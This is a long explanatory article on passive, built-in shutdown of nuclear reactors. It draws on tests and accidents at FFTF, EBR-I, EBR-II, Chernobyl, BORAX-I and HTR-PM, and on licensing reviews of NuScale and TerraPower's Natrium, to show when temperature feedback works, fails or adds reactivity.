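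If operators restarted the pumps at full speed, the sodium would rise again and return more than a dollar of reactivity to the core. They would first have to make sure the control rods were holding the reactor far enough below critical.

### The FFTF tests

Argonne National Laboratory's *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with FFTF Tests* lists the thirteen loss-of-flow tests that the team ran without a scram between July 2 and July 18, 1986. In the first group, small backup motors (pony motors) kept about 9 percent of the normal flow going after the main pumps tripped. In the second group, the pony motors were off, and the sodium circulated only by natural convection.

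| | Number of tests | Starting power | Flow after the pumps stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony motors on | 6 | 10 to 50 percent | About 9 percent |
| Pony motors off | 7 | 10 to 50 percent | Natural circulation only |

The ordinary thermometers above the fuel took about four minutes to respond, which was too slow to follow these tests. For two of the fuel assemblies, the team added thermocouples that reached directly into the sodium and responded in about three seconds.

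In the tests from half power without pony motors, the modules and the core's own feedback made the reactor subcritical. The sodium leaving the hottest instrumented assembly peaked at about 510 °C, 85 °C above its starting temperature and 400 °C below its boiling point. With the pony motors on, the peak was about 493 °C.

These margins are comfortable, but the tests began from mild conditions. At half power and full flow, the sodium warmed only half as much in the core as it would have at full power. The pumps in the secondary loops kept running, and operators slowed the cooling fans about a minute before each pump trip to keep temperatures in the heat exchangers steady. The tests therefore simulated the loss of the main pumps, not a blackout of the whole plant. As at EBR-II and HTTR, the reactor kept a protection system, but engineers had modified it so that it would not scram the reactor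 as soon as the pumps stopped.

The modules also made it harder to learn about the core itself. Lucoff wrote in 1987 that their effect "overwhelms structural feedbacks", such as those from the steel around the fuel expanding, and recommended more tests without the modules. The thirteen tests show that an oxide core with gas expansion modules can survive a loss of flow from half power, but not whether the same core would have survived without them.

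Computer models varied in how well they matched the test results. The model used before the tests treated the core as a single channel, so it could not show how sodium redistributes between hot and cool assemblies during natural circulation, and it predicted temperatures that were too high. A later calculation with six channels predicted a peak temperature within 22 °C of the measured one, but about 40 seconds late. Argonne National Laboratory's more recent model of three of the tests agreed well with the measured power, flow and temperature.

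Lucoff also wanted a practical way to test the feedback in any plant that relies on it. Technicians can test a trip breaker by opening it, but nobody wants to stop the coolant pumps at power every few months to check that the core still responds correctly. He proposed that FFTF develop routine measurements, like the small changes in power and flow described above, that could confirm the feedbacks without deliberately causing an accident.

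### Latches that let go and rods that float

Other passive devices insert absorber rods instead of letting neutrons escape. One is a magnetic latch that releases its rod when the latch gets hot. Iron alloys lose their magnetism above a temperature called the Curie point, which depends on the alloy. In the latch, an electromagnet holds the rod through a piece of such an alloy, and hot sodium from the core flows past it. As the sodium approaches the Curie point, the magnet's grip weakens and the rod falls, even though the current is still on. Japanese engineers tested a latch of this kind in the experimental fast reactor Joyo, mainly to check that it would hold the rod reliably in normal operation.

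In another device, pumps push sodium coolant up through a channel fast enough to float the rod above the core. When the flow drops, the rod sinks into the core. BN-800, a large sodium-cooled power reactor in Russia, has rods like this in addition to its ordinary ones.

Both devices have moving parts but need no signal, which puts them in the IAEA's Category C. A bent channel could stop either kind of rod, as it could stop a rod that falls after an ordinary trip, but a fault in the sensors, logic or breakers would not affect either device.

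The devices differ in which accidents they cover:

| Device | What makes it act | Pumps stop | Heat sink lost, pumps running | Control rod withdrawn, pumps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas expansion module | Falling pump pressure | Yes | No | No |
| Floating rod | Falling coolant flow | Yes | No | No |
| Magnetic latch | Hot sodium above the core | Yes, if hot enough | Only if hot enough | Only if hot enough |

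The latch responds to the most causes, but only after the heat reaches it. In EBR-II's heat-sink test, the sodium leaving the core got cooler, so a latch there would not have released its rod. The rod was not needed, because feedback was already reducing the power. The latch could add the most when a control rod is withdrawn, since the pumps keep running and the other two devices do nothing.

### The rods went in at HTR-PM

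HTR-PM is a power plant at Shidao Bay in China with two helium-cooled reactors that drive one turbine. Its fuel particles resemble HTTR's, but they sit inside graphite balls the size of billiard balls. The operators cut the power to the helium blower and feedwater pumps at one reactor in August 2023 and at the other in September, while each was producing 200 megawatts of heat. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* reports that both cooled down naturally, without any emergency cooling or powered cooling system, and that the researchers described this as the first demonstration of inherent safety at commercial scale.

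Power Magazine did not mention that the reactors scrammed. GRS, Germany's main technical organization for reactor safety, explains in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* that the loss of power triggered a scram and that the control rods helped end fission. The test was meant to show that decay heat could leave the core without pumps.

The confusion comes partly from the word "inherent". The researchers used "inherent safety" to mean both that reactor power stabilizes itself at a very low level and that decay heat escapes passively. The 2023 tests provide direct evidence only for the second. Temperature feedback must have contributed to the drop in power, but because the rods were inserted, nobody can tell from the result whether feedback alone would have been enough.

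The heat removal was still an important result because removing heat gets harder as reactors get bigger. As a rough estimate from the decay heat curve for water-cooled reactors, a reactor that had been running at 200 megawatts would still produce about 2.6 megawatts an hour after shutdown and 1.2 megawatts after a day. That is more than HTTR's panels removed. The Chemical Engineer's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* reports that the researchers monitored the reactor for 50 hours. Temperatures first rose to around 900 °C, below the fuel's limit of 1,620 °C, then fell and leveled off.

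HTTR's rods stayed still, but the reactor was small and its cooling panels kept running. HTR-PM was much larger and needed no powered cooling, but it used its rods. Evidence that a helium-cooled power plant could shut down without either moving its rods or using powered cooling therefore has to come from calculations that combine results from the two reactors.

### First criticality is not a shutdown test

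In 2025, the US Department of Energy started a pilot program to bring at least three new reactors to criticality by July 4, 2026. A first criticality shows that a new core can sustain a chain reaction and that its designers calculated the amount of fuel correctly. It does not test built-in shutdown, because operators normally bring a new core to criticality at so little power that the fuel hardly warms and temperature feedback has almost no effect. The core also produces hardly any decay heat.

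Physicists can also heat a critical core with electric heaters and measure how its reactivity changes. This gives them some of the coefficients they need to predict a shutdown, as FFTF's measurements did. But it does not show how quickly the fuel, coolant and structure would heat up relative to one another in an accident, or whether enough heat could escape afterwards. Testing those things requires running a reactor at significant power long enough to build up decay heat, then cutting its cooling while the control rods stay in place.

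## When does built-in shutdown fail or work in reverse?

Every successful test described so far depended on heat removing reactivity from the core, but in some cores heat adds reactivity. This effect melted part of an American reactor core in 1955 and contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. Even feedback that works well against overheating adds reactivity when the core cools, and it can be too weak or too slow for an accident its designers did not plan for.

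### EBR-I and its bending fuel rods

Experimental Breeder Reactor I (EBR-I), EBR-II's smaller predecessor in Idaho, was a fast reactor cooled by a liquid alloy of sodium and potassium. Its staff had noticed that when power was high relative to coolant flow, a rise in power quickly added reactivity. They wanted to see whether the reactor would lose reactivity at higher temperatures, but they had to stop the coolant flow to heat the fuel to the roughly 500 °C they wanted.

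According to the Idaho National Laboratory, the scientist in charge also disconnected the equipment that would have scrammed the reactor automatically before it reached the test temperature. He knew that the core could melt if the manual scram was not timed perfectly, and he told the Atomic Energy Commission about the risk.

On November 29, 1955, the operators made the reactor critical at about 11 watts and set the power rising by a factor of 2.7 every 60 seconds. They planned to scram it at 1,500 kilowatts, which it would have reached in about 12 minutes at a constant rate of growth. But the fuel added reactivity as it warmed, so the rate of growth increased. When it was time to shut the reactor down, an operator first drove in the slow control rods instead of using the fast scram. By the time someone corrected the mistake, part of the core had melted.

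Touran, a nuclear engineer, describes two mechanical effects that changed reactivity in opposite directions (2022). A plate above the core held the tops of the fuel rods. When the underside of the plate became hotter than the top, the plate bulged downward and spread the rods apart, which let more neutrons escape. But if the fuel heated up before the plate did, the rods bowed toward the center of the core, which squeezed them together and raised reactivity. This happens because a core is hotter at its center than at its edge, so the inner side of each rod expands more than the outer side, and a rod held at both ends then bows inward.

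Whether the feedback was positive or negative therefore depended on timing. Hot coolant soon carried heat from the fuel up to the plate when the pumps were running, but if the flow was shut off, the rods could bend while the plate was still cool.

The scram equipment worked, but the team had disconnected the automatic signal and relied on people to time the scram, in a core where any delay made the accident accelerate. Thirty years later, engineers at EBR-II kept an automatic trip armed.

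*The EBR-I Meltdown*, Argonne's report on the metallurgy, describes how workers had to build a temporary shielded enclosure on top of EBR-I to remove the damaged core. The reactor received a new core in 1957, with zirconium spacers and other features to hold the fuel rigid, according to the Idaho National Laboratory history. Touran notes that later designers often left the tops of the fuel pins free inside their assemblies instead, so that neither effect could occur.

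Bending may not explain the whole accident. In *The EBR-I Incident*, Lellouche (1975) recalculated it and matched the measurements far better by assuming that the coolant's feedback had also turned positive in the later stages. Specialists were still revising their explanation twenty years after the meltdown, even though the core was small enough to take apart with a hand-built rig.

### Chernobyl: steam that adds reactivity

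Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor in which water boils in pressure tubes that run through a large stack of graphite. Most water-cooled reactors use the water to slow neutrons. In an RBMK, the graphite slows them whether or not there is water in the tubes, and the water mainly absorbs them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer of them.

This effect changed as the fuel aged. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the agency's safety advisory group, reports calculations made after the accident. With fresh fuel, losing all the cooling water would have lowered reactivity by about $2. Once the reactor had settled into its normal refueling pattern, the same loss would have raised reactivity by $4 to $5. The design documents gave a negative effect in both conditions.

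The change came from removing absorbers. A fresh core contained fixed absorbers to hold down its excess reactivity, and the designers allowed operators to remove them as the fuel burned. The water then did a larger share of the neutron absorbing, so losing it raised reactivity more. Pulling control rods out of the core had the same effect.

In normal operation, a rise in power still lowered reactivity overall, because the hotter fuel had a larger effect than the extra steam. An operator could therefore run an RBMK for years and see it correct small disturbances by itself. On the night of the accident, the reactor was at low power with most of its rods withdrawn, which made the steam effect stronger, so a rise in power increased reactivity overall.

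### A scram that started the wrong way

The control rods had a separate flaw. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, which kept water out of the channel when the rod was withdrawn and made the rod more effective. When the rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-meter core, with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. As the rod began to drop, the graphite displaced the water below it. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the first movement of a scram added reactivity at the bottom of the core.

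The rods were also slow because they fitted tightly in their water-filled channels. They took 18 seconds to go in, compared with two or three in a typical American reactor. At a constant speed, the graphite would have taken about three seconds to push through the lower 1.25 meters of water.

The night's test was meant to find out whether a turbine that was slowing down could go on powering some of the coolant pumps for a short time. The IAEA gives the times of the earlier events, and Nuclear Engineering International those of the last minute:

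| Time on April 26, 1986 | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:28 | Power falls to 30 megawatts of heat during a change of control systems |
| By 01:00 | Operators have fewer control rods in the core than the rules require |
| 01:23:04 | The test begins, and four of the eight running pumps start to slow down |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the trip button |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms show power rising rapidly, above 530 megawatts |
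| 01:24 | The operating log records severe shocks and rods that have stopped partway |

The rods were so far out because operators had withdrawn them to compensate for xenon, a neutron absorber that had built up in the fuel while the reactor ran at reduced power. Withdrawing the rods strengthened the steam effect and left many of them where a scram would at first add reactivity.

The eight pumps had been pushing so much water through the core that it contained little steam, but the water entered close to its boiling point. As four of the pumps slowed, boiling spread. According to the European Nuclear Society's *neutron kinetics*, the share of steam in the channels jumped from a few percent to about 50 percent, and each percentage point added about 0.0003 of reactivity. A rise of 45 points would add 0.0135. The IAEA's figures imply a delayed neutron share of about 0.005, which makes this roughly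 $2.70 of reactivity, far above the $1 at which a reactor becomes prompt critical.

The Doppler effect was still removing reactivity, but it could not stop the surge because the effect was small in this fuel and the fuel needed time to heat up.

Experts disagree about which flaw came first. Some think slowing pumps and slightly warmer water set off the boiling, while others think the scram was the initial trigger. The IAEA group declined to choose and questioned whether the order mattered, since a failed pump or a broken fuel channel could also have set off much the same accident. It did think the scram may have been decisive.

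This changed the group's view of the automatic trips. Operators had blocked a trip that would have acted when the turbine shut down, and the group claimed in its first report, in 1986, that this trip would have saved the reactor. The group withdrew the claim in its 1992 report because tripping the reactor earlier would have inserted the same rods into the same core.

Engineers had discovered the flaw in the rods in 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and said he would correct it, but he made no changes. The plants never adopted the limits he had recommended on withdrawing rods. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. Operators had a minimum number of rods to keep in the core, but they thought of it as a way to keep the power evenly spread. The computer that calculated the current number stood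 about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to update it, and the trip system did not use this figure.

After the accident, the Soviet authorities altered the rods and raised the fuel's enrichment, which made the steam effect less positive.

### Cooling puts reactivity back

At Chernobyl and EBR-I, heating had the wrong effect. In reactors where heating has the right effect, cooling is the problem, because the same physics runs in both directions. EBR-II's reactivity balance shows by how much. If the sodium enters the core 10 °C colder than normal while the flow stays the same, then

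0 = −0.30(P − 1) + 0.0072 × 10

P = 1.24

Power rises by 24 percent. It would double if the sodium were 42 °C colder than normal, a temperature change of the same size as the one that ended fission when the sodium got hotter.

In a pressurized water reactor, cooling the water adds reactivity because colder water is denser and slows neutrons better. A broken steam pipe can cause this cooling. As pressure in the steam generator drops, its water boils violently and draws heat out of the reactor much faster than usual. Boron dissolved in the reactor's water partly offsets the added reactivity, since denser water also brings more boron into the core. Operators remove the boron as the fuel burns, so cooling adds the most reactivity at the end of a fuel cycle.

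Xenon makes a reactor harder to judge in the hours after a shutdown. Iodine, another fission product, decays into xenon, and in a running reactor neutrons destroy much of this xenon as it forms. After shutdown, the iodine keeps decaying but few neutrons are left to destroy the xenon, so the amount of xenon rises for several hours. This helps keep the reactor shut down. The xenon then decays with a half-life of about nine hours and is almost gone after three days.

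A core without its control rods can then start up again, as HTTR did in 2024. That restart was gentle because reactivity increased slowly and the warming fuel soon stopped the rise.

Terrestrial Energy, which is developing a reactor with liquid salt fuel, proposed criteria that would accept long-term criticality after an accident as long as the plant was in a "safe state". The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel that advises the NRC, objected. Its *Summary Report* (2025) calls the idea a significant departure from accepted practice and says that nobody has yet demonstrated that the salt's temperature feedback alone could keep the plant in that state.

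### NuScale's boron problem

The American company NuScale Power designs small pressurized water reactors with no coolant pumps. Water rises through the core and a tall central pipe (the riser), then sinks through the surrounding space (the downcomer) as it gives up its heat. The reactor vessel stands inside a close-fitting steel containment vessel, mostly under water in a large pool.

When emergency cooling starts, valves open and let steam out of the reactor into the containment vessel. The steam condenses on the cold wall, and the water flows back into the reactor through other valves. This can continue for 72 hours without electricity or action by the operators.

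But passive cooling also distills the water. When borated water boils, nearly all the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into almost pure water. The better the cooling works, the more of this dilute water it produces. Boron becomes more concentrated in the core, which lowers reactivity there, while the dilute water collects in the downcomer, beside the core.

NuScale's first design, the US600, had holes in the riser to let borated water mix into the downcomer. In the transcript of an April 2025 meeting, the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2025), committee member Scott Palmtag recalls a flaw that the committee found in 2020. The water level could drop below the holes, which would stop the mixing. If operators then added water to recover from the accident, they might push a slug of dilute water into the core and restart the chain reaction.

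This could add a lot of reactivity at once, unlike the slow restart at HTTR. In a letter in the NRC's records from late 2020, the committee said that it could not rule out fuel damage without detailed analysis, and that someone had to evaluate the risk before the agency licensed a plant.

One NRC staff member went further, arguing in the NRC's *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation* that NuScale's latest changes were inadequate and that the core might be damaged even if operators did nothing, because some boron would slowly escape with the steam. In its reply, the NRC acknowledged that NuScale had found shortcomings in its own work. Specialists had recommended studying certain phenomena early in the design, and the company had not properly followed up. NuScale recorded the problem in February 2020, after the committee's meetings had drawn attention to the dilution.

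NuScale's next design, the US460, raised each reactor's power from 160 to 250 megawatts of heat. The company added riser holes at several heights, including four low ones that keep working as the water level drops. It also put baskets of solid boron in the containment vessel, where the returning water dissolves the boron. For the US600, NuScale had asked for an exemption from an NRC criterion that, as the agency has usually read it, requires a reactor to stay subcritical beyond the short term. It did not request that exemption for the US460.

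Whether the new core stays subcritical depends on several changes that pull in different directions over the 72 hours:

| Change | Effect on reactivity |
|---|---|
| The core and its water cool down | Raises it |
| Xenon builds up, then decays | Lowers it at first, then raises it |
| Samarium, another absorber, builds up | Lowers it |
| Boiling concentrates boron in the core | Lowers it |
| The baskets release boron | Lowers it |
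| All control rods go in except the most effective one | Lowers it |

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards points out that some conditions that help cooling, such as low temperatures and low decay heat, make it harder to keep the reactor subcritical. The worst case is at the end of a fuel cycle, when the water starts with almost no boron.

NuScale calculated that the core would stay subcritical in every case it analyzed. The smallest margin was 28 parts per million (ppm) of boron, so the core would become critical again with 28 ppm less. Predictions of boron concentration in pressurized water reactors are typically uncertain by 50 to 100 ppm, and they tend to be less accurate in cold, unusual conditions.

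According to the transcript, 100 ppm corresponds to about 1 percent of reactivity, the shutdown margin the industry has traditionally required. The 28 ppm margin, with nearly all the control rods already in, is therefore worth about 0.28 percent, or roughly half a dollar of reactivity late in the fuel's life.

Committee members disagreed about how to interpret the number. Ronald Ballinger argued that even 1 ppm would be enough because the calculation was deliberately pessimistic. Palmtag wanted NuScale to say how pessimistic each assumption was, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the hidden margin was 20 ppm or 1,000 ppm.

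NRC staff had checked NuScale's work with a more detailed simulation of how the water flows and mixes. In one example, it gave a margin about 180 ppm larger. If that is typical, the real margin is about 208 ppm, twice the top of the usual range of uncertainty. But Palmtag questioned whether the example was typical, and Ballinger noted that the simulation had no uncertainty estimate.

The staff concluded that the boron would mix well enough. In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted this conclusion and considered the problem resolved. It also advised NuScale to quantify its conservative assumptions and demonstrate enough shutdown margin each time a plant loads new fuel.

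The evidence still comes from calculations and from tests outside a reactor. OKdiario's *Ni bombas ni electricidad externa*, a Spanish news report, says that NuScale and a manufacturer announced the first boron pellets for the baskets on September 1, 2026, and that no plant has installed any. It adds that the company's dissolution tests did not fully reproduce conditions in a real module, so the NRC will require the first plant to test the baskets during startup. The approved analysis stops at 72 hours, before the recovery period in which the committee had first worried that operators might push dilute water into the core.

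### Right direction, but too late

Even feedback that slows the chain reaction can fail to save the fuel. In the early 1950s, many engineers expected steam bubbles to make a water-cooled reactor behave erratically. Samuel Untermyer, a scientist at Argonne, came to believe that boiling would instead slow the chain reaction until it died out (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). He based this on an accident in which a control rod had come out of a small reactor in Chicago.

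Argonne built a test reactor, BORAX-I, in Idaho, and its experiments supported him. Boiling ended one power surge after another. For the last experiment, in 1954, the team chose conditions that would destroy the reactor. They ejected a control rod worth 4 percent of reactivity, or about $6, and power began to multiply by 2.7 every 2.6 milliseconds. It peaked at 13,000 to 20,000 megawatts. Most of the fuel plates melted, the tank burst and pieces of fuel landed up to 300 feet away. The surge released about 135 megajoules, or 38 kilowatt-hours. Steam still removed reactivity, but by the time enough had formed to end the surge, the fuel had melted.

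Speed is also a problem when a pump seizes. In the EBR-II tests, coastdown gave the feedbacks time to work, but a pump whose shaft or bearings seize stops almost at once, however much energy its motor-generator set has stored.

If one of EBR-II's two pumps seized and the flow fell by half (F = 0.5), the balance gives a final power of 54 percent and a core temperature rise only 8 percent above normal. Until the power fell, however, the same heat would go into half as much sodium. The core temperature rise would approach 200 °C, twice its normal value, and the sodium would leave the core at about 570 °C. The flow could also drop by more than half if the working pump pushed some sodium backward through the stopped one.

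Losing both pumps this way would be far worse. Delayed neutrons limit how fast any negative reactivity can reduce the power. If reactivity suddenly drops to ρ dollars, with ρ negative, fission power falls almost immediately to about

P = 1 / (1 − ρ)

of its earlier level, and then declines more slowly. In EBR-II, the average sodium leaving the core would reach about 715 °C, where metal fuel can begin to melt its cladding, when the ratio of power to flow was about 3.4. By then the feedbacks would amount to about −$0.60. Even if they acted instantly, power would drop at first only to

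1 / 1.6 ≈ 63 percent

To keep the ratio at 3.4, the pumps would still have to deliver about 18 percent of normal flow. Two seized pumps would deliver almost none, and natural circulation takes time to build up. Without a fast scram, the core would have little chance. The two pumps are unlikely to seize independently at the same moment, but a shared cause, such as contaminated lubricant or an earthquake, could make both seize.

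### Water in a gas-cooled core

A stopped circulator poses little danger to a helium-cooled reactor, as HTTR showed, but water can get into the reactor. GRS explains that in designs with a steam generator, such as HTR-PM, the water is at higher pressure than the helium, so if a tube breaks, water or steam leaks toward the core.

Water contains hydrogen, which slows neutrons more effectively than graphite does. If water leaks into a core that has less moderator than it could use, more neutrons reach the low speeds at which they split uranium-235, and reactivity rises. The leak therefore has the same effect as withdrawing a control rod, the accident that could also overpower EBR-II's feedbacks. If the water adds $1 of reactivity and each degree of warming removes half a cent, the core has to run 200 °C hotter before reactivity returns to zero.

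The water also causes damage that no change in reactivity can prevent. Steam reacts with hot graphite and corrodes its surface. The extra gas raises the pressure and can open the safety valves, through which radioactive material can escape the cooling circuit. HTR-PM has no pressure-tight containment to hold this material and relies mainly on the coatings of the fuel particles.

According to GRS, the designers placed the steam generator lower than the core to keep water from readily flowing into the core, and the plant can isolate the steam generator and release the pressure on its water side. Isolation and pressure release require equipment to act after a leak, so a reactor that can survive a loss of cooling through its own physics may still depend on valves when a tube breaks.

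Feedback protects a core only when its sign, size and speed suit the disturbance, and these can change without anyone altering the design. A safe response can become weak or dangerous when fuel ages, rods bend or operators remove absorbers. As a similar precaution, the advisory committee asked NuScale to prove its shutdown margin again at every refueling, since a test or calculation for one core loading may not hold for the next.

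## Has built-in shutdown replaced the trip system?

The engineers who tested EBR-II thought that feedback could become a reactor's main protection, with a simpler scram as backup. Forty years later, TerraPower is building a reactor called Natrium at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Its design, like EBR-II's, combines metal fuel, a pool of sodium and strong temperature feedback. It will produce 840 megawatts of heat, about 13 times as much as EBR-II. The NRC authorized its construction permit on March 4, 2026, and work officially began in April, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026).

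TerraPower gave Natrium two trip systems and two ways of inserting the rods, even though Natrium would be a natural candidate among new power plants for replacing the trip system with feedback.

### How Natrium scrams

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*, from November 2025, describes two systems that open the same trip breakers. The main protection system cuts the current to the breakers' undervoltage circuits. A separate system uses the shunt circuits and has different kinds of sensors and electronics. Once the breakers open, solenoid valves lose power and vent a set of pistons, which unlatches the control rods and lets them fall.

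After the Salem failures, plants connected the automatic signal to both coils in each breaker. Natrium goes further by giving each kind of coil its own sensors and logic. TerraPower's preliminary safety report doesn't describe the shunt system in detail, so the committee had to rely on the company's description of it.

The two trip systems still share the breakers, valves and latches. In case the rods fail to unlatch, a signal from either system also starts motors that drive the rods into the core. The motors are an extra precaution, since the safety case doesn't depend on electrical power or operators to shut the reactor down. The rods come in two groups with different shapes, which makes it less likely that one mechanical flaw will stop them all.

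### What feedback adds

The committee credits feedback with a substantial share of the control over Natrium's power. TerraPower has calculated what would happen without a scram if one control rod came out by mistake or the main pumps lost power. Its preliminary results show that feedback should keep the sodium from boiling and the fuel from melting, but some fuel pins could break and release the gas stored inside them. That is somewhat worse than the performance of EBR-II, which came through its tests without damage. Broken pins are far less serious than a melted core, but the owner would still have to deal with damaged fuel and contaminated coolant, which a working scram would mostly prevent.

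### Estimating reliability when nothing can break

Analysts estimate the reliability of a trip system by counting failed parts. This doesn't work for feedback, because heated steel always expands. Built-in shutdown fails when the core gets hotter than its materials can withstand, so analysts must estimate how likely that is in a given accident.

Mueller and Wade (1988), in *Probabilities of Inherent Shutdown of Unprotected Events in Innovative Liquid Metal Reactors*, did this at Argonne for the metal-fueled designs that followed EBR-II. They estimated the uncertainty in each feedback and used accident models to turn these uncertainties into a range of possible peak temperatures. The chance of failure is the share of that range that lies above the safety limit. If the peak temperature follows a normal distribution,

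chance of failure = Φ(−M/σ)

where M is the margin between the predicted peak and the limit, σ is the standard deviation of the peak, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point.

Suppose the predicted peak is 610 °C and the limit is 715 °C, the temperature at which EBR-II's fuel could begin to melt its cladding. The margin is then 105 °C:

| Standard deviation of the peak | Margin in standard deviations | Chance of failure |
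|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 35 °C | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 45 °C | 2.3 | 1 in 100 |

The standard deviations in the table span the range that Mueller and Wade reported, 25 to 45 °C depending on the design and the accident. They concluded that if the scram failed, feedback would generally fail too in between a negligible share and about 0.1 percent of cases. Such an estimate is fragile because, with the same margin, going from the lowest standard deviation in the table to the highest makes failure more than 700 times as likely. With a standard deviation of 35 °C, a model that predicts a peak 35 °C too low would also understate the chance of failure by a factor of 17.

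Most of the uncertainty came from the feedbacks. Mueller and Wade assigned a standard deviation of 20 percent to the Doppler effect and 30 percent to the lengthwise expansion of metal fuel. For the sideways expansion of the core, which did the most to shut the reactor down in their example, they used 20 percent in most conditions and 50 percent when power was low relative to flow.

*Probabilistic Evaluation of Successful Inherent Shutdown in Unprotected Accidents* (Mueller and Wade, 1990), a later version of the work, showed that these errors partly cancel. This can happen in the reactivity balance, for example. After a loss of flow, the core temperature rise settles at 1 + A/B times normal, so the result doesn't change if A and B are both 20 percent larger than expected.

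A failure chance of 1 in 1,000 also means something different for feedback than for a trip system. A trip system with that failure rate would fail about once in every 1,000 demands. For feedback, much of that chance comes from engineers' uncertainty about the fixed properties of one core. If they have misjudged those properties badly enough, the core could overheat every time that accident happens.

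Testing can remove much of this doubt. Mueller and Wade proposed that a plant's license set limits on the overall feedbacks, the pump coastdown and the strength of the control rods. A plant that missed the limits would have to run at lower power. They therefore saw the remaining uncertainty at the design stage as a financial risk to the owner rather than a danger to the public. This holds only if the tests cover the conditions that matter and the core does not change afterward.

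### The margin to positive feedback

The advisory committee wants TerraPower to do this kind of analysis for Natrium before it applies for an operating license. The preliminary safety report didn't discuss the uncertainties in the feedbacks or how much margin they left. The committee asked specifically for the margin to a net positive reactivity coefficient, at which heating the core would raise its power.

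This margin can be smaller than it looks, because the net feedback in a large core is the difference between opposing effects. Suppose that heating removes $0.50 of reactivity through expansion and the Doppler effect but adds $0.20 as the sodium becomes less dense. The net effect is −$0.30, the same as at EBR-II. If each part has a standard deviation of 20 percent, the standard deviation of the total is

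√(0.10² + 0.04²) ≈ $0.11

or 36 percent of the net effect. The chance that the total is actually positive is about 1 in 370. If the whole −$0.30 came from a single effect with the same 20 percent uncertainty, the chance would be about 1 in 3.5 million.

These numbers are only an illustration. Natrium has features that help, such as fuel with no added plutonium, which reduces the reactivity gained when sodium leaves the core. But the feedbacks depend on how the fuel rods bend against the structures that hold them, the effect that helped destroy EBR-I. The committee also warned that the usual simplified calculation, which assumes that power rises and falls everywhere in the core at once, may not be good enough. It asked TerraPower to analyze how close the fuel would come to melting its cladding, too.

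### Keeping the accident small enough

An estimate like Mueller and Wade's covers only the accident it assumes. For a whole class of accidents, such as every loss of flow without a scram, the chance that feedback fails is an average over all the ways the accident can begin:

P = Σ fᵢpᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often version i happens and pᵢ is the chance that feedback fails in it. Mueller and Wade replaced this sum with a single reference case, assuming that careful design could make much worse versions too rare to matter.

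That assumption has a large effect on the result. Suppose feedback fails in 0.1 percent of ordinary losses of flow but always fails when the pumps seize. If seized pumps cause 1 in 1,000 of these accidents, the overall chance of failure doubles to 0.2 percent. If they cause 1 in 100, it rises to 1.1 percent.

Natrium's safety analysis makes similar assumptions. It considers the withdrawal of only one control rod, and it assumes that pumps coast down when they lose power instead of stopping at once. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, if the scram failed and either several rods came out or both pumps seized, the fuel could melt or the sodium could boil.

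An interlock prevents more than one rod from coming out, but TerraPower has not classified it as safety equipment, so it doesn't have to meet the strictest standards for design and quality. The company plans to review the classification before it applies for an operating license, and the committee agreed that it should. If the pumps seize, TerraPower plans to let enough sodium bypass the stuck parts to start natural circulation and prevent melting. The committee wants an analysis of both pumps seizing together.

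TerraPower sorts its protection into five lines of defense, the first of which is made up of features that prevent accidents from starting. In *Integrated Evaluations*, a draft evaluation, NRC staff noted that the company had not assessed the safety significance of these features, which departed from the agency's guidance. They accepted this for a construction permit because TerraPower had developed a process for making the assessment later.

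The interlock shows that built-in safety is hard to separate from added equipment. Feedback needs no signal, but its estimated reliability depends partly on the interlock keeping the accident within the range that feedback can handle. The core may need the scram most urgently when the interlock has failed.

An earthquake could affect built-in shutdown and the trip system at the same time, because it can shake the fuel into a different arrangement and might also interfere with the rods. TerraPower plans to put the reactor on isolators that reduce the shaking, but the committee said the effect on reactivity needs more attention. The risk assessment for the construction permit left out earthquakes, internal fires, floods and high winds, which the company must add before the plant can operate.

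### Did the NRC approve too much too soon?

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025) contains the sharpest public criticism of the project. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, called the plant a "Cowboy Chernobyl". He argued that NRC staff had given in to political pressure and finished their review nine months early by putting off serious questions. He warned that sodium can burn and that "inherent instabilities" could cause a rapid, uncontrolled rise in power, and he objected to the lack of a conventional containment structure.

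Natrium has what the NRC calls a functional containment instead of a conventional one. This is a series of barriers that together limit the release of radioactive material. For the core, the barriers are the fuel cladding, the boundary around the sodium and part of the reactor building above the vessel. Some may leak more than the containments of earlier sodium-cooled designs, and not all count as safety equipment.

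The NRC gives its reasons mainly in the *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025). Sodium stays near atmospheric pressure, so little would push radioactive material out of the plant. The staff also concluded that accidents in which the sodium boils or much of the fuel melts are too rare to include in the licensing basis, the set of events against which the NRC judges a design. They cited several features that make such accidents unlikely, including a "highly reliable scram system".

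Older sodium-cooled designs had to allow for a core disruptive accident, in which melting fuel collects into a more reactive shape and causes a violent surge in power. TerraPower intends to show that this isn't a credible event at Natrium. Its argument relies on feedback, the behavior of metal fuel, and the trip systems, which make unprotected accidents rare. A weaker trip system would therefore make it harder to justify the lighter containment.

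Lyman's comparison with Chernobyl goes too far, because steam added reactivity at Chernobyl, whereas TerraPower expects heating to lower Natrium's reactivity. But sodium-cooled fast reactors can gain reactivity if their fuel moves closer together, and the committee's request for a margin to positive feedback shows that the question is still open.

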